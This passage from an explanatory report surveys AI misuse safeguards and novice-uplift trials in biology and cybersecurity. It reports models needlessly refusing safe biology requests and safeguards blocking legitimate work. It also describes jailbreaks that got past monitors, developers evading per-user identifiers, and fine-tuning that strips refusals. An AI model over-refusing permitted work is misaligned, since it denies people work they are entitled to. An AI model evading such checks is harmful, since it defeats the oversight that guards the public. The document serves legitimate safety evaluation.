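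The original precaution looks reasonable in hindsight. OpenAI has since said that it was mainly meant to prepare for later versions of GPT-5, and those versions were better at biology. The reversal is harder to judge. OpenAI concedes that participants may have had weaker incentives than a real attacker, that some did not use features such as image analysis, and that novices might do better in more favourable conditions. It argues that such conditions are not the relevant standard. But its own specialists feared a persistent novice who learns to use every feature, and one trial seems weak evidence for ruling out that threat.

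### A risky question in ChatGPT

Much like Anthropic, OpenAI expects an attacker to probe its models persistently over weeks or months. It worked with outside specialists to map the stages of making and using a known virus as a weapon. The steps it marked as critical are ones that several kinds of attacker have to take, where failure makes an attacker give up or lose a lot of time, and where AI's help could be central. OpenAI also considered attackers who spread their questions over several accounts, steal someone else's account or come back after a ban.

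OpenAI sorts biological content into three categories. Weaponisation covers help that has almost no legitimate use. High-risk dual use covers detailed help with work on biological agents that can reproduce, which might be used to develop either a vaccine or a weapon. The low-risk category covers general explanations of the science.

When a ChatGPT user asks for detailed help with a dangerous virus, the first safeguard is the model's training. OpenAI trains its models to refuse all weaponisation requests and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. With GPT-5 it added "safe completions", a training method based on how safe the answer is rather than on what the user seems to intend. The model can then answer an ambiguous question in general terms, where an older one might have refused or answered in full. OpenAI also uses other controls, because training does not prevent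 every unacceptable answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), training by itself produced acceptable answers to 92% of a set of difficult prompts written by red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety.

OpenAI also uses monitors, its version of classifier guards. A fast classifier flags text about biology, and a slower model then classifies the reply and determines whether the user may see it. The monitors cover all traffic to the "thinking" versions of GPT-5, which reason before they answer. They check the user's messages, the model's use of outside tools and its final reply.

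OpenAI tested the slower monitor on deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. The monitor caught 84% of the content it should have caught. Of the content it flagged, 65% was dangerous and the rest were false alarms. OpenAI chose this balance because it preferred false alarms to misses. In real use, the share of flags that are false alarms could be higher or lower, since ordinary biology questions are easier to recognise as harmless but dangerous ones are much rarer than in the test.

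OpenAI also uses automated systems and reviewers with expertise in biological threats to check conversations for violations of its rules. It bans users who try to create a biological threat and tries to recognise them if they open another account. In extreme cases it may notify the police. To test this process, OpenAI ran two days of red-teaming conversations through it. The process flagged every red-teamer active on those days for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This result is encouraging, but someone who attacks a chatbot all day is unusually easy to detect.

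Enforcement matters most when every filter fails, which has happened in testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them all. The institute later found one against GPT-5 that evaded every layer of safeguards. It had inside information about the safeguards that an ordinary attacker would lack. OpenAI says that anyone developing the GPT-5 attack would have triggered many flags and eventually lost their account.

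This argument is a good one about people who invent jailbreaks but weaker about novices who copy them, because a novice makes none of the failed attempts that would have given the inventor away. To guard against novices, OpenAI depends on hearing about the jailbreak early, through its bug bounty and social media monitoring, and on signs in the novice's own conversations.

ChatGPT agent shows its user what it is doing as it works, so forbidden material could appear briefly in that display even if the monitors then blocked the final answer. OpenAI thought such fragments were unlikely to contain enough detail to be dangerous.

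OpenAI also tested novices directly. Contractors with scientific training outside biology took two one-hour quizzes about making biological agents, one with ordinary web resources and one with ChatGPT agent and its safeguards. With ChatGPT agent, the average score rose from 45% to 51% for one biological agent and fell from 38% to 37% for the other. OpenAI has cited this result as evidence that novices cannot piece together dangerous help from many innocent-looking questions. But OpenAI designed the test to detect only a large effect, so a modest gain remains possible, and a one-hour quiz poorly represents what an attacker could do in weeks.

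### The same question in another company's app

GPT-5 was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology and also released through the API. If the physics graduate asks his question through a study app whose developer pays OpenAI for access to the model, the model has the same safety training and the same monitors check the exchange. But OpenAI knows only the developer's account, so it may be unable to tell whether the dangerous questions come from one student, several students, or the developer.

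OpenAI's solution is the safety identifier, a code for each user that developers can send with each request. The code should stay the same for each user and reveal nothing about them, so OpenAI advises developers to scramble the email address or customer number it is based on. If an app repeatedly sends requests for harmful biological information, OpenAI will recommend that the developer use identifiers, and may withdraw access if the developer declines.

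When an identified user looks suspicious, OpenAI can start by delaying the answer. Many apps stream replies, showing the words as the model produces them. OpenAI can hold back the stream while it runs extra checks, and the user sees the answer only if it passes. In other cases, a monitor runs while the model is writing and can cut the reply short. The delay makes an innocent user wait a few moments, so OpenAI suggests that developers add a loading symbol.

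If OpenAI is highly confident that the user has broken its rules, it blocks the user's identifier, and every later request with that identifier returns an error. OpenAI currently has no way to lift a block, even a mistaken one. The developer could presumably give a wrongly blocked customer a new identifier, but an attacker would also want one.

How well the block works therefore depends on whether the developer's registration process can stop blocked users from opening new accounts. OpenAI handles this itself in ChatGPT but tells developers using the API to do it for their own apps. This is easy for a university that gives each student one login, but hard for a free app that accepts any email address, because a blocked user can return in a few minutes and look like a new customer.

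Developers have a strong reason to try to prevent misuse, since OpenAI can punish the whole organisation. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high level of risk gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI stops the organisation's access to GPT-5, including for users who did nothing wrong.

The arrangement assumes that the developer is honest. Developers who want the forbidden answers for themselves control the identifiers and can't be trusted to report their own behaviour. OpenAI looks for signs that a developer is trying to get around the safeguards, and may delay answers until its checks finish, review the account by hand or suspend it. It may also ask for payment or identity details before letting a developer use the model.

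Some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI does not keep their data. OpenAI still screens the model's replies to these customers for biological and chemical risk and can act on what it finds. But because it does not keep the replies, reviewers cannot search months of them for patterns.

| | ChatGPT | Another company's app, through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Training and monitors | OpenAI's biological safeguards apply to every exchange | The same safeguards apply |
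| What OpenAI knows about the user | His account and its history | The developer's account, plus a code for the user if the developer sends one |
| First response to suspicion | Blocking the answer, or human review | Delaying or interrupting the answer, or human review |
| Penalty | A ban, and in extreme cases a report to the police | A block on the user's code, and loss of access for the whole organisation if violations continue |
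| Who keeps him from returning | OpenAI | The developer |

OpenAI tested the API route separately. Over ten days, 19 people with biology doctorates spent about 380 hours looking for jailbreaks and shared their findings with one another. They reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Three produced information that OpenAI considered specific enough to be of practical use, and OpenAI says its monitor would have blocked all three. In a larger public exercise run through the testing company Gray Swan, participants made 28,367 attempts, of which about 1% succeeded. OpenAI reviewed 60 of the successes and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors.

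The results suggest that GPT-5's training was much easier to get past than the monitor, but they rely on OpenAI's own judgement of what the monitor would have done. The testing group FAR.AI spent 80 hours on the API and found one potential attack that got past the monitoring, but it made the answer substantially worse. Anthropic's red-teamers had found the same trade-off.

### Automation, instructions and fine-tuning

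A threat model for the API has to include what users cannot do in the ordinary chat window, above all automation. OpenAI chose half of its 19 API testers for their background in computational biology and asked them to test whether the API could speed up the use of biological design tools. This concern is about people who already know what such tools are for.

Products have begun to offer some automation too. ChatGPT agent lets a person with no programming skill start a long series of searches and actions with one sentence, but OpenAI decides which tools the agent has. At launch, OpenAI blocked the agent from certain websites linked to illegal activity and limited its command-line downloads mostly to images and some public datasets. Developers who build their own agents on the API choose the tools themselves, and those restrictions don't come with the model.

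A dishonest developer could also try to use system instructions to make the model ignore its safety rules. OpenAI trains its models to put its own instructions first, the developer's second and the user's last. A developer can limit the model to cookery or make it speak like a pirate, but should be unable to switch off the rules on biology. Because the models learn this ranking through training, they sometimes fail to follow it. In OpenAI's tests, the faster version of GPT-5 did worse than its predecessor at following this ranking.

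Fine-tuning goes deeper than instructions because it changes the model itself. OpenAI's own testers use extra training to produce helpful-only models, which shows that training can remove refusals. A provider that lets customers fine-tune can screen the training examples before the job starts, test the finished model for lost refusals, and monitor the requests people send to it. Chan and colleagues warned that screening may be easy to circumvent. Testing the finished model can reveal changes that weren't apparent from the examples, as long as the test questions cover the right subjects.

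OpenAI's monitors and Anthropic's classifiers are separate from the model that writes the answer, so a customer who trains away the model's refusals does not change these filters. They protect against a fine-tuned model only if the provider runs them on it, so an assessor should first establish whether it does. OpenAI handles safeguards for customised models separately from its biology checks. It is also withdrawing self-serve fine-tuning, which is reducing the number of people who can try to train away refusals.

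### Cybersecurity and the account's record

Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches High in cybersecurity by removing the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating on a larger scale. It could do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. The definition does not mention novices, and such a model might be most dangerous in the hands of people who are already competent.

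GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, was the first general-purpose model for which OpenAI put safeguards in place at the High level. OpenAI was again unsure that the model had reached this level, but treated it as High because it could not rule the capability out. GPT-5.4 passed all three of the tests that OpenAI uses as warning signs, completing 11 of 15 attacks on simulated networks in one of them. OpenAI considers strong results on these tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, since the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice an intruder.

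OpenAI reuses the threat model it wrote for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released the month before. It divides requests into three groups. Low-risk dual use covers educational and ordinary security work. High-risk dual use includes large-scale scanning and complex techniques for exploiting flaws, without actual damage. Harmful actions, such as stealing passwords or producing working malware for use against someone else's systems, go beyond dual use. OpenAI trains the model to help as much as it can with dual-use work in general and to refuse harmful actions. This is more permissive than its rule for biology, where the model withholds detailed help on dual-use topics. Security professionals need detailed help with dual-use work every day, and an attacker's request can look just like theirs.

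OpenAI therefore relies more on what an account does over time. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it moved suspicious users to a weaker model. Anthropic later did something similar with Fable 5, but it passed blocked questions, rather than users, to Opus 5. OpenAI dropped its measure with GPT-5.4 and began to combine blocks on single messages with penalties for accounts.

The controls a customer meets depend largely on whether OpenAI keeps the customer's data. If it does, OpenAI monitors use and acts later against malicious users. If it has agreed to keep nothing and the customer has not joined its vetted programme, classifiers block high-risk messages directly, because OpenAI has less opportunity to study that customer's record.

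When an account collects enough flags, OpenAI examines it more closely with automated tools and sometimes human reviewers. It may then warn the user, cut off the strongest cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. Dual-use requests can also lead to these measures if they show signs of malice or escalate toward something harmful. Safety identifiers let OpenAI apply the measures to an individual user of an app. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "relatively coarse-grained" and expects it to interfere with valuable work. To offset this, it offers Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives businesses and other legitimate users the high-risk dual-use capabilities after they verify their identity.

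### GPT-6 Astra and the vetted defender

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers well-resourced attackers and smaller operations, including people who combine individually acceptable steps across several sessions, accounts or products, and people who take over a trusted user's account. OpenAI also guards against harmful actions Astra might take without being asked.

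Astra's limits can now depend on who is asking. OpenAI trained the model with a second, stricter boundary for refusals, and can apply it to accounts it rates as higher risk. For those accounts, Astra declines most of the dual-use security work it would do for other users, and the monitors take more of the account's activity into account. OpenAI trained a similar setting for biology. These settings are much more targeted than a ban, because a user who raises suspicion loses help in the areas of concern but can still use the account for things like homework.

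The standard model also became harder to jailbreak. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure the models without the monitors. An attacker who can retry freely could still get through a model that fails about one time in twelve, so the outer filters and the account's record remain necessary.

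OpenAI at first limited the most advanced security work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) had set out two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models without the filters that normally surround them. Daybreak Red offers models specially trained for security research, which also refuse fewer requests. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, has them make legal declarations about their work and monitors what they do. Since September it has required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful.

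The two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, unlock very different requests. OpenAI measured how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for the public and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue. Removing the outer filter made almost no difference because Sol was still trained to refuse them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in Daybreak Red, completed 95%. For requests to find, analyse and patch flaws, Blue raised completion to 100% for both Sol and Astra.

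The top tier changed again on 5 November 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorised security research, to selected Daybreak Red customers. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI rates the model Critical, one level above its predecessor, and will offer it to all approved Red customers over the following weeks. By default, API requests must come from approved networks. This is a sensible defence against the theft of trusted accounts, because someone who stole a customer's API key would usually need access to the customer's network too.

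### The cost to legitimate users

These controls can block or interrupt legitimate work by students, researchers and security workers. During the tests of ChatGPT agent, red-teamers reported 25 cases in which the model was needlessly cautious about safe biology. Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests in OpenAI's tests, up from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the rate of unsafe answers to the most severe requests fell from 5.7% to 0.2%. That trade-off seems worthwhile, though the extra refusals affect people who didn't cause the problem.

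OpenAI has been building a special access programme for professional biologists, which considers an applicant's purpose and security. Approved users would get detailed answers on dual-use topics, but weaponisation would stay blocked. The programme suits established laboratories better than students or amateurs, whose questions may be just as innocent but who have no institution to vouch for them.

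OpenAI warned before Astra's launch that its safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intends. They can interrupt long tasks that have no obvious connection with cybersecurity. If the monitor for unauthorised actions by the model pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. Developers whose products depend on long tasks have to plan for this, and their customers may never learn why a task stopped.

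### Whether attackers go elsewhere

Some security researchers say the restrictions on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI partly shares this concern. It created Daybreak because it expects attackers to use AI quickly and on a large scale, and it concedes that its ordinary filters block legitimate defensive work.

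The objection is convincing for skilled attackers, who can run a downloadable model and, by Bengio and colleagues' estimate, would wait less than a year for a given capability. Defenders can still use that delay to repair software if they have the stronger model in the meantime. This is a good reason to give more defenders access quickly, but a much weaker reason to remove the controls for everyone else.

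It applies less well to a person who can't program. Moving from ChatGPT to OpenAI's API gains him little in biology, because the API has the same monitors. His easiest alternative is another company's chatbot with weaker filters, or an app built for misuse, and OpenAI can do nothing about either. A ban may even push him to one of these, where OpenAI, the only company that had noticed him, can no longer monitor him. Astra's stricter setting for suspicious accounts gives him less reason to leave, because he can still get help with his homework.

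## Trials that measure how much AI helps novices

In an uplift trial, researchers give people without expertise a task like one an attacker would face, let some of them use an AI model, and compare the results. OpenAI relied on such a trial when it decided in March 2026 that GPT-5 had not reached the company's High level in biology. Anthropic relied partly on a different trial when it decided that Claude Opus 4 might need stronger safeguards. The results seem to conflict. In one trial, novices with AI scored two and a half times as high as those without it when they wrote plans, but in the other, novices with AI did no better at the full series of laboratory steps for producing a virus.

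Researchers run these trials partly because tests of the model alone have become too easy. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biology, well above human experts. Such a score shows what the model knows, but not whether a beginner could get that knowledge out of it and use it. Few developers had tested this with people by July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials*, a comparison of seven AI companies, listed a trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. OpenAI published its quizzes with ChatGPT agent the same month.

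### How a trial works

Researchers recruit people who meet their definition of a novice and usually assign them at random to work with or without the model, so that the groups should otherwise be alike. Everyone gets the same task, and graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model.

Most of the evidence discussed here comes from four trials. Anthropic published two in 2025, both about written plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports eight weeks of laboratory work that the non-profit Active Site organised. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of computer-based tasks by SecureBio and the company Scale AI.

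| Trial | Novices | Comparison group | AI group | What graders scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's planning trial | Contractors, in groups of 8 to 10 | Basic internet resources | Also Claude, without safeguards | A written plan for acquiring a biological weapon |
| Anthropic's jailbreak trial | 24 people with a technical background but no biology | Internet search | A helpful-only model, or a safeguarded model with a ready-made jailbreak | A written plan for acquiring an infectious virus |
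| Zhang and colleagues | 57 people, 10 of them from fields such as English and philosophy | Internet without AI | Several companies' models, with safeguards | Answers to biology questions and computing tasks |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 people with at most two weeks' practice in the main techniques | Internet without AI | Several companies' models, with safety classifiers off | Physical samples, such as living cells |

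Participants differ between trials and from typical chatbot users. Half of those in the laboratory trial were studying or had studied a biological science, while Anthropic's jailbreak trial excluded people with that background. Some participants in the computer trial had experience testing language models. Background could raise or lower the measured benefit of AI, because a biology student needs less help than a philosophy student but is better at spotting a wrong answer.

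The comparison group should have whatever an attacker could use without the model. Hong and colleagues allowed search engines, textbooks, scientific databases and YouTube, but blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries above search results. Participants in both groups could read forums but could not post on them or message anyone. A real beginner could ask a stranger on Reddit what had gone wrong. If participants can't do that, a chatbot may look more useful than it is, because it is the only thing available that answers questions.

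Internet access without AI is a sensible baseline for developers who measure uplift against the tools of 2021 or 2023. It is less useful for judging what a provider achieves by banning a user, who would still have AI search summaries and other companies' chatbots.

How far a trial's result applies to users of the public product depends mostly on which version of the model was tested. A helpful-only model shows how much uplift a novice could get if every safeguard failed. If that uplift is small, it should also be small for the public product, because safeguards can only reduce help. A large uplift does not mean that product users would get the same, because they would first need a jailbreak that left the answers intact. OpenAI's quizzes used the ordinary product, so they measured the uplift users would get at the time, but not how much the safeguards affected it.

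Graders can give a written plan marks for each correct part, even if one mistake would ruin the whole project. A laboratory trial tests whether the work actually succeeds, for example whether the cells are alive. But laboratory trials take months, so newer models have usually replaced the ones tested by the time anyone reads the results.

### Plans on paper

For its planning trial, Anthropic gave contractors up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Contractors given AI used the ordinary Claude.ai product with the model's safeguards removed. They could also use the product's research tool and a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

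The comparison group averaged 25%. The group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much, and the group with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%. In its threat analysis, Anthropic had put the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 times. The Opus 4 result was below that limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3.

That caution was justified, because averages from groups of 8 to 10 people are imprecise. Anthropic reports a margin of 13 points either side of both the 25% and the 63%. At the extremes of those margins, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, and the limit of 2.8 is well within that range.

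Anthropic also set a threshold for significant added risk at an uplift of 5 times or a gain of 0.8 in the raw score. Neither was possible in this trial, because the comparison group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, a gain of 0.75. A ratio depends heavily on how badly the comparison group does, which is a good reason to look at both groups' scores as well.

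Every plan contained a critical error, so even one that was 63% right would fail if someone followed it as written. This is somewhat reassuring about the 2025 model, but a real attacker could work for longer than two days and correct mistakes along the way. Anthropic describes written trials as much weaker stand-ins for real attacks, which also depend on materials, practical skill and persistence.

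Anthropic's jailbreak trial more closely resembles the situation of someone with only the product. The company gave eight people internet search, eight a helpful-only model, and eight a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The tool stood in for a jailbreak that a novice might copy from someone else. Participants could spend up to 16 hours on a plan for acquiring an infectious virus.

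The people with the helpful-only model did significantly better than both other groups, while the jailbroken model gave no clear advantage over a search engine. The difference between the two AI groups is an estimate of how much of the benefit the safeguards and the jailbreak's side effects removed, which in this trial was most of it.

The trial was small, however, with eight people in a group, so a moderate gain could easily go unnoticed. The jailbreak tool also had technical faults at first, so Anthropic gave the group using it a third day. Staff confirmed that the tool got answers about virology out of the model, but participants may still have lost time or patience because of the early faults. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and warns against assuming that every jailbreak damages the answers as much.

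### Biology at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of difficult biosecurity problems. Most were questions with fixed answers, while others involved designing DNA fragments or writing code. Novices had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets.

In the trial, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, or about 3.4 times. This is a large improvement, but novices with AI still got most answers wrong. The trial's headline figure, that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers for each wrong one.

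One set of questions, the Virology Capabilities Test, is about working out what went wrong in virus experiments. Novices averaged 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts averaged 22%. With AI, the novices could produce answers that would have required a specialist a few years earlier. The result doesn't show that they were better virologists than the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI.

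The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49%, compared with 25% for novices with AI. Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants were not using the models as effectively as they could have. About 83% of those with AI tried to check its answers. Even so, when people with AI said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time.

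People using AI models did clearly better than the models alone on one test, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. But some participants had found its questions in full online, which is a simpler explanation than people and models working well together. On a long virology task, AI made no significant difference. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody needed a model to find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help, so it is hard to know how much of the result was due to providing the paper.

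The most worrying claim for product users, made in this trial's summary, is that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting dual-use information. The fuller account reports only that 89.6% gave "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards". The researchers based this figure on participants' written responses, which they labeled using language models. Participants who didn't mention safeguards may have got past them easily, or they may never have asked for anything the safeguards were meant to block.

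Many of the questions came from ordinary biology tests, and a chatbot should probably answer those for a student. Participants also used the models through the study's own platform, so the AI companies would not have had an individual history for each of them, as they do for ChatGPT and Claude users. Most of the main models available were older than the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in 2025. Claude Opus 4 was an exception, but only 11% of participants used it. The evidence supports the claim that safeguards in early 2025 rarely got in the way of novices working on dual-use questions. It does not support Zhang and colleagues' broader conclusion that current safety techniques hardly reduce dangerous use.

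They also suggest that a plausible but misleading answer might deter an attacker better than a refusal, which prompts him to try elsewhere. That might work on a novice, who can't spot honest mistakes either. It would also mislead a student whose innocent question was mistaken for an attacker's.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether the advantage on paper would also appear in laboratory work. Their participants, mostly undergraduates from the Boston area, attended 39 four-hour laboratory sessions between June and August 2025. They tried to measure tiny volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. The middle three tasks formed the core sequence, which stands in for making a virus from its known genetic code.

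The researchers set goals but gave no instructions for reaching them, and they trained participants only in safety and in how to use AI. Participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. Everyone worked under a pseudonym, and couriers mixed the samples from both groups, so that graders wouldn't know who had AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). By itself, a difference of one person is almost no evidence of whether AI helps.

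Intermediate results suggested that AI helped. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days earlier on average. The researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the others reached the step. The difference in cell growing was just short of statistical significance across all participants. It was significant among those who attended nearly every session, but that result deserves less weight because it depends on excluding the other participants.

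Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. They estimated that AI would multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62. They put the probability of some benefit at about 85%.

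The trial provides no evidence that a modest gain at each task multiplies into a large one over a whole project. The same statistical model put the gain for the whole core sequence at 1.32 times, but that estimate is just as uncertain, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

### What nine successes can show

A trial can fail to find a real effect if it is too small or its task is too hard. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. At those rates, around 150 participants would have been enough. The actual rates were far lower, and a result based on nine successes is consistent with many explanations.

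The researchers calculated afterwards that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them. The trial's results make a very large benefit at ordinary laboratory tasks unlikely, at least with these models and users, but they are consistent with either no benefit or a moderate one.

The trial also differs from a real attack in ways that could affect the result. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, while an attacker would have to find equipment and order materials. Hong and colleagues did not test that stage, where a chatbot might help a great deal or hardly at all. Participants were also not allowed to study at home in the evenings, as an attacker could. An attacker might also use AI better than the participants did, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. But participants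 who used AI heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

This appears to be the trial behind OpenAI's decision on GPT-5, but it is rather indirect evidence about that model. GPT-5 came out on 7 August, day 28 of the 39, so participants did most of their work with older models. Those who used GPT-5 at the end may also have been trying to fix mistakes they made weeks earlier.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares this trial with the one by Zhang and colleagues and suggests that AI may help novices much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That fits both results. But the trials also differed in their tasks, participants and measures of success, so comparing 4.16 with 1.42 may overstate how much more AI helps with digital work.

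### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain from practice and find hard to put into words. For example, a biologist who has grown cells for years can see that a dish looks unhealthy before any measurement confirms it. A better chatbot won't help a novice much if he fails mainly because he lacks this kind of skill, but the next model may remove the problem if he fails because the chatbot gives him wrong information.

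In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, says that making a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. The article adds that nobody can learn from a textbook alone how to work out why a delicate experiment failed. The laboratory trial gave this view some support, as participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows what a technician's hands are doing.

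Other results of the same trial count against it. Researchers had expected growing cells to be especially difficult because it depends on sterile technique and visual judgement, which people usually learn from a mentor, but more than half of the novices managed it without a mentor or AI. They had much more trouble assembling DNA, where they first had to identify the correct fragments and chemicals. That information can be written down, but the models often got it wrong. People with AI asked for their materials sooner than the others, though they were about equally likely to ask for the right ones.

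Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants with AI seem to have noticed, as they thought it less useful in the eighth week than in the second. Over the same period, participants without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a new analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of the participants' conversations. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. In one comparison, a model from mid-2025 recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model got both right.

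This seriously challenges any reassurance drawn from the 2025 result, because it suggests that the novices were held back partly by a fault in the models that developers have since reduced. But correct advice does not guarantee a successful experiment, and Rodriguez and colleagues agree that written help has limits. Few people in either group produced the virus, and better advice about DNA would not have helped someone whose cells kept dying. Only another laboratory trial could show how many more novices would finish with a 2026 model.

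Machines could also do some of the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems that carry out biological tasks on a computer, includes a trial in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which assembled DNA. This weakens the argument that manual skill will always be the obstacle. The result matters more for people who can already use such a robot than for someone with only a chatbot account, who would need the machine and a way to connect the model to it.

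Anthropic has not taken a firm position on how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. When it released Opus 4, it reported that the experts it surveyed generally considered tacit knowledge important, though some thought it might be overstated as a barrier. Anthropic was then funding longer studies of the question, and it was still supporting such work in April 2026.

### Experts with newer models

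Anthropic's trials of Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model from 2026, used people with doctorate-level training in biology, so the trials give only indirect evidence about novices. In one trial, biologists without weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Those with Mythos Preview used a helpful-only version. Graders looked for 18 kinds of critical failure, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

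Procedures written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet. Still, nobody wrote a complete procedure, and the best attempt with Mythos Preview had two critical failures. Anthropic adds that even a perfect procedure would be difficult for experts to carry out.

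In a separate exercise, more than a dozen experts tried to develop dangerous plans with the model's help. Several observed that it helps most where the user knows least, which would be a concern with novices, though one expert suggested that people may simply miss the model's mistakes outside their own field. The experts also found that the model tended to build on a user's flawed idea without challenging it, so a novice could spend months on an idea whose flaws a specialist might notice.

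Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the virus procedure alone, with extra software tools. In five attempts it averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who worked with it. The biologists' training therefore seems to have added little to the written procedure. Similarly, novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues often did worse than the models alone. If that pattern holds, a novice who copied the model's procedure might have one about as good as the biologists'. The novice would still need to get past the safeguards, find the procedure's remaining errors and make it work in a laboratory.

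## A model safety case that counts attackers and their effort

Uplift trials estimate how much a model could help a novice, and red-teaming shows how hard it is to get past the safeguards. A company deciding whether to put the model into a chatbot needs to combine the two. A filter that adds a month to an attacker's work might stop nearly everyone or hardly anyone, depending on how long attackers are prepared to keep going. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate harm from the hours testers spend getting past the safeguards.

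A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated setting. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of a safety case from a British military standard and describes two kinds for AI misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model is too weak to be dangerous. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model could help an attacker but argues that safeguards prevent it from doing so. Clymer and colleagues write a control case for an imaginary developer and do not specify the type of harm.

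The safety case follows five steps that the UK government's AI Security Institute recommended in February 2025 in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. A developer first states what its safeguards must prevent, and preferably which attackers it has in mind. It then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether all this is enough. The institute wants outsiders to gather or review some of the evidence. Some of its staff helped to write the safety case, so the case is not independent support for the principles.

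The imaginary developer wants to show that the expected harm from its assistant stays below a chosen threshold. It argues that the assistant could add serious risk only by helping novices cause harm in one particular way, that the developer's safeguards and responses to new attacks keep this risk below the threshold, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

### Measuring the effort

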